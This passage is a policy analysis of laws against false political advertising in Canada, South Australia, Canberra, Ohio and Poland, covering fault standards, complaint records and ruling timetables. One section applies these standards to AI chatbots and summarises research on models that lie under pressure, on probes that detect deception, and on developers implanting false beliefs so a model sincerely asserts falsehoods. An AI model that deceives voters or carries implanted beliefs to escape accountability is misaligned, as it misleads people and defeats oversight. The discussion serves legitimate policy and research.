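The differences matter most when there is little evidence. In 2019 the communications director of Canada's Conservative Party claimed on Twitter that Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, was under police investigation. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Government Prohibit the Spread of Falsehoods in an Election?* (2021) describes the claim as completely untrue. If a party printed a claim like that in an advertisement in South Australia, a statement from the police might be all the evidence a complainant needed. In Ohio, the complainant would also need evidence that the party had doubts, such as a staff member's email warning that the story was weak. In Canada even that email might not be enough, because it might show only that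 the party suspected the claim was false, not that it knew.

### How Canada lost the word "knowingly"

Canada has banned some false statements about candidates since 1908. Until early 2019, section 91 made it illegal to "knowingly make or publish any false statement of fact" about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect an election. In 2018 Parliament dropped the word "knowingly" and replaced the broad reference to character and conduct with the present list of false claims, about matters such as crimes, citizenship and education. The maximum penalties were a $50,000 fine and five years in prison.

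The officials behind the change thought the word "knowingly" was redundant. One of them assured committee members that a person who republished a false story on Facebook, believing it was true, would not usually face a charge (openparliament.ca, 2018). In another passage on openparliament.ca, the same official explained that drafters often consider it bad practice to put "knowingly" in a prohibition that already mentions an intent. Section 91 mentioned the intent to affect the election, and a separate part of the Act created the offences.

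Conservative members proposed keeping the word. The committee rejected their amendment after the general counsel to the elections commissioner advised that anyone who intended to affect the result would have to know the statement was false. That doesn't follow, because a volunteer who shares a false story about a candidate's criminal record may intend to take votes from the candidate and still believe the story.

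The Canadian Constitution Foundation, a charity that litigates over civil liberties, challenged the new wording. According to the Law Times' *Court hears constitutional challenge to election law prohibiting certain false statements*, the foundation argued that the government's reading made the word "knowingly" in the old version meaningless, although courts presume that Parliament does not add words for no reason.

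### The Ontario court's reasoning

The foundation relied on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects expression but allows reasonable limits. Under the Oakes test, Canada's version of proportionality, a limit must serve a pressing and substantial purpose, be rationally connected to that purpose, restrict the right as little as possible, and do enough good to justify the restriction. Both sides accepted that section 91 limited expression and that protecting elections from false information was a pressing and substantial purpose. They disagreed about whether the section restricted expression as little as possible.

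In *Canadian Constitution Foundation v Canada*, the Attorney General agreed that section 91 would be unjustifiable if it covered accidental falsehoods, and argued only that it did not. Gaumond (2021) explains in *Why a Canadian Law Prohibiting False Statements* that this concession narrowed the dispute further, to what section 91 meant.

The Ontario Superior Court ruled on 19 February 2021. It began with the text of section 91, which required an intention to affect the election but did not mention knowing that the statement was false. It then compared section 91 with the rest of the Act, where Parliament had written in a knowledge requirement when it wanted one. Section 408, for example, forbids a party leader to give the Chief Electoral Officer information that the leader "knows is false or misleading". Reading an unwritten knowledge requirement into section 91 would have been inconsistent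 with that pattern.

The government's evidence of what Parliament had meant did not help its case. Jean-François Morin, an adviser from the Privy Council Office, had told the committee that a judge might take "knowingly" to mean that offenders had to know they were breaking that particular section. The court called his statements "incorrect and potentially misleading". Mylène Gigou, who directed investigations for the elections commissioner, swore that the section covered only statements the speaker knew were false, but she also said it could cover people who were wilfully blind or reckless about the truth. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies, the court thought her evidence showed the confusion that follows when Parliament leaves the mental element unclear.

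The judge concluded that removing the word had extended the offence to people who did not know their statements were false. Both sides agreed that the restriction would be minimal only if it required such knowledge, so the section failed.

The ruling is therefore a better guide to the wording of section 91 than to what free speech requires. The government never offered a serious defence of a recklessness or negligence standard, so the judge did not have to answer one. The case shows that a country considering such a standard should state it expressly, but it is weak evidence that the standard would be unconstitutional.

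### How Canada restored it

The court refused to suspend its decision, so the section immediately lost its effect in Ontario and its status in the rest of the country became uncertain. The government did not appeal. The Government of Canada's *Study of Bill C-30* (2021) explains that a budget bill fixed the problem by adding "knowingly" to the two offence provisions linked to section 91, one for individuals and one for entities.

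Section 91 itself, in the version published by the Government of Canada, still lacks the word "knowingly", but the offence provisions now include it. A sincere mistake can therefore breach the prohibition without being an offence. The official described roughly this arrangement to the committee in 2018, before the offence provisions contained the word.

A knowledge standard protects honest speakers, but it may also protect dishonest ones. Gaumond reported in 2021 that nobody had been convicted under section 91 or its predecessors in more than a century. The law expressly required knowledge for most of that time, so the lack of convictions is consistent with knowledge being very hard to prove, though there may also have been few cases worth prosecuting.

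Canada has not added a milder penalty for careless falsehoods about candidates. The Government of Canada's Strong and Free Elections Act (2026) raises the maximum administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, to $25,000 for individuals and $100,000 for corporations and other entities, but these penalties cannot be used to enforce section 91. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-25* (2026) defends the Act's new offences, including the one about false voting information, on the ground that they capture "only intentional, blameworthy actions".

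### Why South Australia's strict rule has survived

The text of section 113 does not mention knowledge, the same defect that invalidated the provision challenged in Ontario. The Supreme Court of South Australia nevertheless upheld section 113 in *Cameron v Becker*, and the facts of that case show that the rule is less harsh than the label "strict liability" suggests.

The ad in *Cameron* was about school closures. Rob Lucas, a Liberal politician, had said that a Liberal government would close fewer than 200 schools. The defendant said he believed Lucas had meant that any school with fewer than 300 students might close. Section 113 provides a defence for people who took no part in deciding an ad's content and could not reasonably have known it was wrong. The defendant could not use this defence because he had approved the text.

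That defence suits a newspaper that prints a party's ad, or perhaps a candidate whose head office sends out a leaflet without consulting them. It does not protect the person who wrote the leaflet, however careful they were. But two of the judges in *Cameron* said in passing that an older defence was also available under *Proudman v Dayman*, a 1941 High Court case. If a defendant points to evidence of an honest and reasonable mistake of fact, the prosecution must disprove it. The defendant's mistake in *Cameron* may have been honest, but the court did not think it reasonable. It found that the ad grossly distorted what Lucas had said.

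In practice, a South Australian advertiser has a good chance of escaping conviction for a reasonable mistake, but not for a careless one. The standard is close to negligence, though the prosecution does not have to prove carelessness at the outset.

The penalties are also much lighter than Canada's, with small fines and no prison term. This alone does not explain the court's decision, but it probably makes the absence of a knowledge requirement easier to justify, because someone who believes a false claim and fails to check it risks a fine rather than prison.

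South Australia also separates correcting an ad from punishing the advertiser. According to the Electoral Commission of South Australia, the commissioner's power to request a retraction depends only on what the ad contains, so the commissioner need not decide whether anyone lied. When Peter Malinauskas retracted his claim about secret health cuts in 2021, he could say that his office lacked the evidence without admitting dishonesty. A correction is still damaging, as Jay Weatherill complained after the free-range egg ruling, but less so than a conviction.

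Since June 2026, Welsh ministers have had a duty to prohibit false or misleading statements of fact made to affect elections to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. They may decide whether the ban requires knowledge or recklessness, and have not yet done so. In *When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable*, Barajas-Servin (2026) concludes from the Canadian example that whether a statement is false and whether the speaker is culpable are separate questions, and that criminal penalties are harder to justify when a law merges them. South Australia's practice suggests that a law could also require fault for a penalty but not for a correction.

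### What a knowledge standard would mean for an AI

A court can infer what a campaign director knew from emails, testimony and what any competent director would have known. It is harder to say what would count as evidence that a chatbot knew something. Evans and colleagues think it may eventually be useful to ascribe beliefs to some AI systems. They suggest that a good method would ascribe beliefs that predict how a system behaves when it acts competently and that correspond to the computations causing that behaviour. They still prefer to check an AI's statements against the facts rather than against its beliefs.

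If a rule depended on what an AI system believed, developers who wanted their systems to lie with impunity would have a reason to make them so hard to interpret that nobody could establish what the systems believed. An AI service made of many interacting models could also mislead people without any one component contradicting its own beliefs. Similarly, a company has arguably lied when its spokeswoman sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, even though she herself has not.

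Evans and colleagues describe a loophole they call strategic delusion, in which a system comes to believe the falsehoods that its training rewards. This could happen unintentionally, or a developer could deliberately give the system false beliefs on subjects where deception is useful and accurate beliefs everywhere else.

The first two reasons are about evidence, so better tools might weaken them. The third would remain even if an examiner could read beliefs perfectly, because the model would sincerely believe its claim. Canada's knowledge requirement gives human campaigners a mild version of the same incentive, since a party that avoids checking a useful rumour never learns that it is false. But a developer may be able to make a model believe a falsehood, which a party cannot easily do to itself.

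### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a kind of negligence standard, a ban on what they call "negligent suspected-falsehood". They say "suspected" because the people judging a statement will not always know whether it is false either.

Under the definition, evaluators make two judgements. They first decide whether the statement is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation. They then decide whether an AI could have recognised the problem when it made the statement, given the information it could easily access and the abilities of AI systems at the time. The particular system's ability does not count, because a company could otherwise escape responsibility by deploying a weak system. The system's reason for making the statement does not matter either.

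In their example, a sales system claims that a company's hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all other systems doing similar work would have given a more accurate answer or said they did not know. This comparison fails if every hat seller trains its system to exaggerate, and rival campaigns' chatbots could have the same problem. Evaluators could then build their own benchmark systems solely to score statements for accuracy.

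Labor's ramping ad shows how the scoring would work. If a chatbot had told voters on 28 February 2022 that ramping was "worse than ever", evaluators and benchmark systems would each give the statement a score between 0 and 1. The statement would be a negligent falsehood if both scores fell below a threshold, here 0.5. The figures below are invented.

| When the chatbot makes the claim | Evaluators' score | Benchmark systems' score | Negligent at a threshold of 0.5? |
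|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, before the 2022 figures are available | 0.02 | 0.6 | No |
| After the February figure is published | 0.02 | 0.03 | Yes |

The evaluators give the same low score both times because they can look back at the February figure. The benchmark systems can use only the information available when the chatbot spoke, so the score they give falls once the figure is released. Martin's excuse likewise works for the first broadcast but fails for any repeat.

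If the threshold were 0.7, the first statement would be negligent too. That might be a better result, because "worse than ever" is a very confident claim from a speaker with no current figures. Evans and colleagues note that even a statement more likely true than false could be unacceptable if the system sounded much surer than it should have been. The chatbot could easily have avoided the problem by saying that ramping was very bad in October and that it had found nothing more recent.

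A negligent falsehood resembles a mistake that fails the test in *Proudman v Dayman*, because in both cases a sincere belief is an excuse only if it was reasonable. But a court asks what a reasonable person would have believed, while the AI standard depends on what other AI systems can do, so it would become stricter as those systems improve.

### Measuring what a model believes

A knowledge standard would be more attractive if examiners could measure a model's beliefs, and researchers made progress on this in 2025. One approach compares a model's answers in different settings. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) asked models factual questions neutrally to find out what they believed, then put them in situations that gave them a reason to say something else. Many of the most capable models contradicted their neutral answers, and larger models knew more but were no more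 honest.

This method suits election claims fairly well, because an examiner can use it without access to the model's internal workings. But a contradiction is weaker evidence of dishonesty if the neutral answer changes with the wording of the question, as it may on obscure local matters.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect deception from the internal activity of an open-weight model. When they set the probe to wrongly flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses in their tests, which included a scenario about concealing insider trading. They still considered it too unreliable to be a robust defence.

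Their caution was justified. In *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of detecting lies on more than 70,000 responses from four models. All three systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone did not reveal whether the model had lied, which is when a court would most need the help.

Strategic delusion also looks more practical than it did in 2021. For *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues trained models on artificial documents that all treated some false claim as true. The models often applied the claim to related problems, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally much as they represented real knowledge. The technique worked poorly for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. A false claim about a state government's hospital budget contradicts no such facts, so a developer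 could probably implant it. The experiment does not establish that models drift into convenient beliefs without deliberate training.

Belief measurements are therefore better used as supporting evidence than to decide a case. A clear contradiction between a model's measured belief and its statement could justify a heavier penalty once evaluators had found the statement negligently false. If the law required proof that the model knew the statement was false, every case would depend on a disputed test, and a developer who had made the model believe the falsehood would pass it.

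### Whose fault should count

A falsehood from an AI may involve the developer that trained the model, the deployer that built a chatbot on it, and the campaign that decided what the chatbot is for. Evans and colleagues divide responsibility between the developer and the "principal", whoever instructs the system, which could be the deployer or the campaign. The developer is responsible if the system does not reliably aim at the truth, and the principal is responsible if its instructions lead the system away from the truth. The two can also agree on who will bear which risk. If the system relied on an outside source that seemed trustworthy, the falsehood was probably not negligent and nobody should be penalised.

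A campaign chatbot might tell a voter that the government will close the local hospital under a plan that does not exist. If the campaign gave the chatbot a briefing note describing the plan, the campaign is responsible, just as if it had printed the note. If the briefing was accurate and the model made the plan up, the developer is mainly at fault, provided that comparable models would not have done the same. The deployer may share the blame if it switched off a feature that checked answers against sources. If a normally reliable newspaper had wrongly reported the plan, the chatbot made a reasonable mistake.

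Existing election laws cover some of these cases more clearly than others. Section 113 plainly covers a campaign that approves an AI-written leaflet, and *Cameron* suggests that approving the text counts as taking part in determining its content. If a chatbot's messages counted as advertisements, a campaign that never read them could argue that it took no part in determining their content, but it would also have to show that it could not reasonably have known about the false statement. A court would do better to ask what ordinary testing would have revealed, because excusing a campaign that didn't know about the particular sentence would reward campaigns for not checking.

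Canada's standard leaves a larger gap. If nobody at the campaign, the deployer or the developer knew that the chatbot would invent a hospital closure, nobody had the knowledge the offence requires. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the 2026 reforms extend liability to people who knowingly help commit an offence. This does not cover a developer who merely released a carelessly made product.

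A knowledge requirement still makes sense for prison terms, and for a campaign that writes a false briefing or a developer that trains a chatbot to make a false claim. In those cases people hold the relevant knowledge, and investigators can look for evidence of it in emails and training records. Negligence is a more workable standard for ordinary penalties, and the fault should fall on whichever party could most easily have prevented the falsehood. The chatbot's operator can stop it from repeating the claim and send a correction to the voters who heard it without waiting to establish whether anyone was to blame.

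## What the complaint records show

A law can define falsity carefully and still have little effect on what campaigns publish. In 2026 more than 31,500 people in New South Wales signed a petition for truth-in-political-advertising laws. Supporters of such laws usually point to South Australia's experience. In a 2026 opinion piece for The New Daily, *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?*, Bill Browne argued that these laws are viable because South Australia's has operated for 40 years. That record is good evidence that an electoral commission can run such a law, but much weaker evidence that the law makes ads more accurate.

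### Complaints in South Australia

South Australia's electoral commissioners gained the power to request corrections in 1997. By about 2019, they had asked advertisers to withdraw or retract an ad at least 27 times, or four or five times per state election. The commission received 38 complaints about misleading advertising in the 2018 election, and 14 of them lacked the evidence it needed.

ECSA counted 218 alleged breaches of the Electoral Act in 2022, up from 85 in 2018, and 117 of the 2022 allegations concerned misleading advertising. The commissioner found no breach in 83 of those cases, and in another 10 the complainant supplied too little evidence for a proper assessment. The remaining 24 led to 9 requests for a retraction, 11 requests to stop publishing, 2 requests for some other remedy and 2 warnings, but no prosecutions. Farrell gives slightly different figures, 122 objections and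 12 requests for removal, but ECSA handled the complaints itself and its breakdown covers all 117 allegations.

These figures do not show how many ads were false. Some of the 83 allegations that failed were probably about opinions or predictions, and others may have been about accurate statements that left a false impression, which section 113 allows. The commission also lacks the means to investigate complaints in any depth, so the complainant has to supply the proof, and a false claim can survive because nobody outside the party has the figures to refute it. The other 24 allegations may correspond to fewer than 24 false ads, since several people can complain about the same one.

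Complaints could have increased since 2018 even if parties didn't lie more. The commission had introduced an online complaint form, which made complaining easier, and campaigners had moved more of their advertising to social media, where anyone can take a screenshot. Farrell also counts 63 objections in 2010, with only two requests for removal, so 2018 may have had unusually few complaints.

There is less evidence about the March 2026 election. Farrell, writing the day before polling, knew of no reported retraction or objection, and he took the law's limited use as a sign that it was working. But the lack of reports by then is weak evidence, because a breach may not become public until polling day. During an earlier by-election in the Adelaide seat of Dunstan, the commission would not comment on a complaint about a Liberal ad while it was investigating. According to AAP's *Utterly remarkable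 intervention on eve of by-election*, the party acknowledged the breach less than an hour before the polls closed.

In 2026 the commission received several complaints about volunteers for One Nation, a right-wing party, according to Cove (2026) in *One Nation accused of handing pre-filled how-to-vote materials*, although these may fall under rules other than the truth-in-advertising law. On 1 May the Premier of South Australia (2026) announced an independent review of the election, which will also assess whether the commission ruled on complaints, including those about misleading advertising, promptly and consistently. The South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *2026 state and voice election review* names the reviewer as Tom Rogers, a former head of the Australian Electoral Commission. His terms of reference include misleading advertising, which suggests that the campaign drew some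 complaints about it.

### Canberra and Ohio

The Australian Capital Territory's commissioner received 32 complaints under section 297A in 2024 and upheld one, about the Labor ad that misquoted Leanne Castley on abortion. The ACT Electoral Commission's *Report on the ACT Legislative Assembly Election 2024* (2024) explains that most of the others failed because the ad contained nothing presented as fact. In a few cases the ad did make a factual claim, but the commissioner decided it was not inaccurate and misleading.

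Canberra and South Australia both had roughly one complaint for every 10,000 voters, although Ng describes Canberra's total as very few compared with South Australia's. Canberra's election had about 279,000 voters. South Australians cast nearly 2.5 million ballot papers in 2022, two for each voter, so about 1.2 million people voted.

The parties do not seem to have made most of Canberra's complaints. The Liberals told Ng they had made one, and Independents for Canberra, a local party, said it had made two. Labor and the Greens said they had made none. Members of the public or other candidates presumably made many of the rest, which might explain why so many complaints concerned material the law doesn't cover. The territory had budgeted $301,000 for two temporary staff to help with the work, or about $9,400 per complaint if the commission spent it all.

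Ohio's records cover a longer period. Anyone could complain to the Ohio Elections Commission, and a panel of its members then decided whether there was probable cause to continue. The 2014 *Brief of Amicus Curiae Ohio Attorney General Michael DeWine*, filed with the US Supreme Court, gives the outcomes. From 2001 to 2010 the commission found violations of the law on false statements about candidates in 90 cases and dismissed 48 after a hearing. Complainants withdrew or abandoned another 112, and the commission dismissed 260 for lack of probable cause.

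| Place and period | Cases | Cases that led to a finding, request or warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia, 2022 | 117 | 24 | 21% |
| Australian Capital Territory, 2024 | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Ohio, 2001–2010 | 510 | 90 | 18% |

Most complaints failed in all three places. A supporter of these laws could take that as evidence that officials are careful not to punish opinions, and a critic could say it shows that the laws mostly generate groundless accusations. The share of complaints upheld isn't enough to settle the argument, because it depends on who complains as well as on what the ads contain. If only party lawyers with good evidence complained, the share would be high even in a very honest campaign.

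### Vetting and the chilling effect

Complaint counts also leave out the ads that campaigns decided not to run. *Submission to the Inquiry into the operation of the 2024 ACT Election* (Ng, 2025) has the best evidence on these ads. Ng's 34 interviewees included five former premiers, five electoral commissioners and eight party directors or secretaries. She recruited interviewees by approaching people with relevant experience and asking them to suggest others.

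The South Australians largely agreed that the law had changed how parties prepare their ads, mainly through the legal vetting and dossiers of evidence that Jay Weatherill and others described. One party claimed to have wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars pulping campaign material because a single word or sentence might have led to an adverse ruling.

Even so, all the South Australian interviewees denied that the law discouraged people from saying things they were entitled to say. Ng suggests this may be because the law doesn't cover opinions or predictions. Campaigns there can still be harsh. David Gully, a former deputy electoral commissioner, called the 2022 state election probably the most "spiteful" he had seen in a long time.

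The pulped material shows why a chilling effect is hard to rule out. Ng does not report what the offending word was. If it was false, the law did what parliament intended, but if it was true and hard to prove mid-campaign, the law had a chilling effect, because the party suppressed a legitimate claim out of caution. The party officials she interviewed may also differ from an outsider on what counts as a chilling effect, since a lawyer can regard removing a doubtful claim as ordinary checking.

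Her sample provides the least evidence about the people such a law is most likely to silence. A major party can pay for legal advice and reprint a leaflet, but a residents' group that receives a complaint might give up. DeWine worried about this in Ohio, where the law applied to bloggers and people with homemade signs as well as to campaigns, and a violation could lead to six months in prison. The danger is less serious in South Australia because the fines are small, but answering a complaint still takes time and confidence.

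### Complaints as a campaign tactic

Ng's interviewees were less positive about how parties use the complaint process. Sam Hooper, a lawyer and Liberal volunteer, told her that in 2018 and 2022 each side lodged multiple complaints to "bog the other side down". A former party official said both major parties had strong legal teams for this purpose and behaved equally badly. Gully had seen no sign of the tactic up to the 2010 election.

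Complainants can also use a successful complaint in their campaigns. Mick Sherry, the state's electoral commissioner, told Ng that complainants had gone to the media to say the independent umpire had found that their opponent lied. This misrepresents the ruling, since a breach of section 113 does not require a lie. Handling complaints also took up much of Sherry's time while he was supposed to be running an election, and according to Farrell, he planned to double the number of investigating staff for 2026.

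The complaint counts only partly support this account. The total for 2022 fits it well, but the 38 complaints in 2018 were fewer than Farrell's 63 for 2010, when Gully saw no tactical complaints. These two counts may not be comparable, because Farrell's total for 2022 is higher than the commission's. Complaints could also become more tactical without becoming more numerous. One detailed complaint from a party's lawyers can take longer to answer than ten from members of the public.

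Ohio's procedure was more tempting to campaigns because the panels met in public, and a campaign could advertise a finding of probable cause before anyone had decided whether the statement was false. DeWine reviewed 21 complaints from 2010 and 2011 about statements on ballot measures, and 16 appear to have reached a panel within a week of the election. He also noted that complainants typically dropped their cases after the vote, which suggested to him that many had only wanted the early finding.

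That suspicion is reasonable, but both patterns also have innocent explanations. Campaigns advertise heavily in the last week, so sincere complaints would cluster then too. After the vote, a complainant may have no money left to pursue the case, or no reason to. DeWine doubted that the law was constitutional and was pointing out its faults to the court, so he had little reason to dwell on these explanations.

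South Australia has no equivalent of the probable-cause finding, so parties there have one less reason to file a weak complaint. A party can still announce that it has complained, and its opponent still has to respond to the commissioner. Ng found no evidence of tactical complaints in Canberra, but the parties there have fought only one election under the law. Her interviewees said South Australia's parties took decades to adopt the tactic.

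### Trust in the commission

Electoral commissioners elsewhere in Australia told Ng that they feared judging ads would damage their reputation for neutrality. AAP's *Let voters be the judge on election lies* reports that Jeff Pope, the acting federal electoral commissioner, is similarly reluctant and thinks voters should make up their own minds about campaign material.

South Australia's experience is fairly reassuring on this point. Ng's interviewees there agreed that the commission's reputation for impartiality had not suffered, and voters seem to share this view. In ECSA's post-election surveys, 79 percent of voters agreed that it had run the 2018 election impartially, and 85 percent agreed in 2022. The share who disagreed has stayed at around 4 percent since 2014, so the increase came mainly from people who had previously been neutral.

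Trust therefore rose between two elections even as the commission dealt with many more complaints. But the survey covered the conduct of the election as a whole, and a voter could think that officials had counted the ballots fairly without having heard of the ruling on ambulance ramping. The commission lists changes to electoral boundaries and a general suspicion of politicians and the media as the reasons for distrust in 2022, and does not mention rulings on ads. A better test would be to survey a party's supporters soon after the commissioner had ruled against it.

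The 2026 election will make later surveys harder to interpret. Smithson (2026), in *Hefty rise to SA election voting chief’s $300,000 pay packet revealed*, described weeks of controversy over the vote count and support from all sides of politics for an independent review of the commission. If trust has fallen since then, the count is a more likely cause than the policing of ads.

### Whether the ads are more accurate

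Many people who work under these laws believe the laws improve campaigns. Mike Rann, the former South Australian premier, told Ng that the state's law had a "conditioning effect" on political debate. Andrew Braddock, a Greens politician in Canberra, thought the 2024 campaign was a little more tempered than earlier ones. They know the campaigns far better than an outsider could and may well be right, but they were judging from memory, and Rann describes the law as one his side of politics introduced.

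A small number of complaints would not confirm their impression, because it could mean that the ads were honest, or that people did not know about the law or thought complaining was pointless. Nick Tyrrell, president of the Canberra Liberals, told Ng that running a misleading ad might help a party more than a retraction would hurt it. Some falsehoods also fall outside the system. Labor's secretary in Canberra, Ash van Dijk, described anonymous letters sent to an entire suburb, claiming that the government would demolish all the houses and build apartments. Because the author was unknown, nobody could make them withdraw the claim.

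Ng's interviews in places without these laws provide a rough comparison. Parties there varied in how carefully they checked their ads, and generally consulted lawyers only when a negative ad might be defamatory. They said they tried to be accurate anyway, because being caught lying is embarrassing. The contrast with South Australia suggests that its law has made checking more thorough, though Canberra's parties reported no change in their practices. More checking should prevent some errors, but we can't tell from the interviews how many.

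None of this evidence measures the accuracy of the ads themselves. Researchers could measure it by comparing state and federal campaigns in South Australia, because section 113 does not apply to federal elections. South Australians voted in a state election in March 2022 and a federal election in May, and the same major parties advertised in both. Researchers could collect the factual claims from each campaign and have fact-checkers score them without knowing which law applied.

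State and federal campaigns also differ in other ways, including their issues and who approves the ads, so the researchers would need the same comparison from a state without such a law, such as Victoria. If state ads were more accurate than federal ones in South Australia, and the gap was much smaller in Victoria, section 113 would be a likely reason. The study would still not measure the effect of a ruling on an ad that had already run, and it would depend on fact-checkers agreeing about what counts as false.

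A rule for persuasive AI would be easier to evaluate than section 113. Nobody can rerun the 2022 election without that section, but researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions before and after its developer becomes subject to a rule and count the false statements each time. They would have to keep the questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train the chatbot to answer only those questions accurately. Complaints would be a poor substitute for these tests, because the person talking to the chatbot may be the only one who sees a false statement, and may believe it.

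## Who decides, how quickly, and what happens to the advertisement

South Australia's electoral commission (ECSA) does not have the staff to monitor election advertising. It acts under section 113 only when somebody, usually one of the major parties, complains. ECSA's *Candidate Briefing Session* (2026) required candidates in that year's election to complain in writing through the commission's website and attach their evidence, because the commission would "not conduct research or gather further evidence".

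The commission then asks the advertiser to respond. The response often raises something only the complainant can answer, so the commission goes back to the complainant, and sometimes to the advertiser again. Lawyers from the Crown Solicitor's Office advise on whether the ad breaks the law. That office also acts for the state government, which is awkward when the governing party is on one side of the complaint, though the commissioner makes the decision.

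John Rau, a former attorney-general of the state, told Ng that the commissioner has to behave like a "judge and jury in the matter of a few days, on inadequate evidence". He still thought nobody else could do the job in the time available.

The commission aims to resolve most complaints within five business days, but in 2022 it usually missed that target. Even a ruling that meets the target may come too late. In 2026 early voting opened to all voters on Saturday 14 March, a week before polling day. A complaint made on Monday 16 March that took five business days would have been decided on Monday 23 March, two days after the election. To avoid such delays, Mick Sherry, the commissioner in 2022, gave advertisers less time to reply as polling day approached. A week before the vote, he might give them until the next morning, and on polling day he wanted an answer within two hours.

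Short deadlines work only if the advertiser answers. The day before the Dunstan by-election in 2024, the commission publicly asked the Liberal Party on X to get in touch about a Labor complaint. The Liberals had advertised that "SA Labor's new GP patient tax" was bad for the health system. Shteyman reports in *Libs withdraw election ad after 'unusual' intervention* that the premier, Peter Malinauskas, assumed the commission had failed to get a reply privately, while the Liberal leader said his party was easy to reach. The ad referred to a real dispute over a legal reinterpretation that made doctors in large clinics liable for payroll tax, but Labor had not introduced a tax on patients. The Liberals did not admit this until almost everyone had voted.

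### Two standards of proof

The commissioner decides on the balance of probabilities (whether a breach is more likely than not). A court can convict an advertiser only if the prosecution proves the breach beyond reasonable doubt. The lower standard makes sense because a retraction harms a party much less than a conviction does.

It makes less sense that the Supreme Court must also be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt before it orders a retraction. If the evidence leaves the commissioner 70 percent sure that an ad is inaccurate and misleading, he can ask the party to retract it, but he will probably lose in court if the party refuses. A party with a good lawyer can work this out, so parties have the least reason to comply in close cases. Canberra's looser wording avoids this problem.

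Parties in South Australia generally comply anyway, and Ng reports that the commissioner has not gone to court to get an advertisement withdrawn or retracted. Steven Marshall's refusal to retract his $302 claim in 2018 brought him some bad publicity, but his party won the election three days after the ruling.

Advertisers argue about a request more often than they refuse it. In 2022 several exchanged letters with the commission over the wording or placement of a retraction, which in some cases delayed its publication by several days. Others argued that their social media posts were not advertisements. The Electoral Act does not define "advertisement", so they sent the commission dictionary definitions that supported their case.

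### Sixteen days for a misquotation

The one complaint that Canberra's commissioner upheld in 2024 should have been among the easiest to decide. *2024 ACT election Submission* (Browne, 2025) reports that Leanne Castley was asked in 2020 whether women should readily be able to obtain abortions, and answered "definitely no". Labor's ad quoted her as saying that "women should definitely not be allowed abortions". Anyone comparing the two texts can see that Labor had replaced a question about easy access with a statement about a ban.

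| Date in 2024 | Event | Days before polling day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October, 10:25 pm | The commission receives the complaint | 18 |
| 2 October | The commission acknowledges it | 17 |
| 8 October | Early voting opens | 11 |
| 17 October | The commissioner finds a breach and tells Labor to stop running the ad and retract it | 2 |
| 18 October, morning | Labor publishes the retraction | 1 |
| 19 October | Polling day | 0 |

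By the time of the ruling, Canberrans had been voting for nine days. Ed Cocks, a member of the Legislative Assembly, later asked how much of the delay came from deciding whether the ad was true and how much from procedure. The ACT Electoral Commission's *Answer to question taken on notice* (2025) gives no breakdown but describes the steps. Staff first found the ad and Castley's original statement, checked whether section 297A could apply and looked for supporting documents. They wrote to Labor for comment, waited for its reply, then wrote again to ask which platforms and media outlets had carried the ad and how the party had distributed it. They then applied the legal test, and the commissioner made his decision.

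The commission says a considered reply to each request for comment usually takes more than 24 hours. Fairness requires that Labor see the complaint and have a chance to answer it, since Labor might have had a recording of Castley saying exactly what the ad claimed. But two exchanges of letters, at two or three days each, account for less than half of the sixteen days. The commission was also handling 31 other complaints during the campaign, so the complaint probably spent some of that time waiting for someone to be free.

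The second letter to Labor also seems to have come at the wrong stage. The commission needed to know where the ad had run to decide where the retraction should appear, but not to decide whether Labor had misquoted Castley. The commissioner could have ruled on the quotation, asked Labor to stop running the ad, and settled the form of the retraction afterwards. If Labor had received the kind of overnight deadline that Sherry sets in South Australia, the commissioner might well have done this before early voting opened.

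Another complaint took even longer. Leigh Cox, who ran the Independents for Canberra campaign, told Ng that his party complained about a Labor ad three and a half weeks before polling day and received a decision only one or two days before it.

### Deciding within a day

Poland's election law has ordinary courts decide complaints, on a much tighter timetable. A candidate who believes campaign material contains false information can apply to a regional court, which must rule within 24 hours. Either side then has 24 hours to appeal, and the appeal court has another 24 hours to decide. The court can ban the material and order a correction, an apology and a payment to charity. Under the Polish timetable, a complaint made on the night of 1 October would have had a final ruling by the night of 4 October, four days before early voting began in Canberra.

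The European Court of Human Rights has twice found that Polish courts using this procedure violated freedom of expression. *Kwiecień v Poland* (2007) concerned an open letter that urged the head of a district office to withdraw from the 1998 local elections and criticised the way he did his job. The Polish courts treated everything in the letter as a statement of fact and found it untrue. The European court held that they should have considered whether some of it was opinion. It accepted that election disputes need quick decisions, but warned that speed should not unduly weaken the parties' procedural protections, particularly the defendant's.

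*Brzeziński v Poland* (2019) was similar. Before the 2006 local elections, a candidate distributed a booklet attacking the mayor and local councillors. A court banned the booklet and ordered him to correct it, apologise and pay money to charity. Almost thirteen years after the election, the European court found that the Polish courts had not given adequate reasons for restricting his speech.

In neither judgment did the court condemn the 24-hour limit itself. The mistake in *Kwiecień* was failing to separate fact from opinion, which a slow court can also do, but it is easier to make that mistake overnight, particularly with a long text about somebody's conduct in office. A judge could safely have compared Castley's answer with Labor's quotation within a day. The "soft on crime" leaflets in *Hanna v Sibbons* needed more thought, because the judge had to work out what readers would take as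 fact and what as Labor's conclusion. A sensible timetable would therefore allow a day for checking a quotation or a published figure, and longer for any claim that requires interpretation.

### Deciding before broadcast, or after the vote

Australian television once tried the fastest possible arrangement, checking political ads before they aired. At the 2001 federal election, the commercial stations believed that consumer law applied to political ads, and they had a professor of trade practices law approve each one. Bruce Hawker, a Labor strategist, told Ng that the professor rejected even broad claims, such as that voters would be better off under Labor, because nobody could substantiate them. Hawker said the government could ask public servants for figures to support its ads, but Labor, then in opposition, had no department to ask. The stations dropped the system in 2002 after taking legal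 advice.

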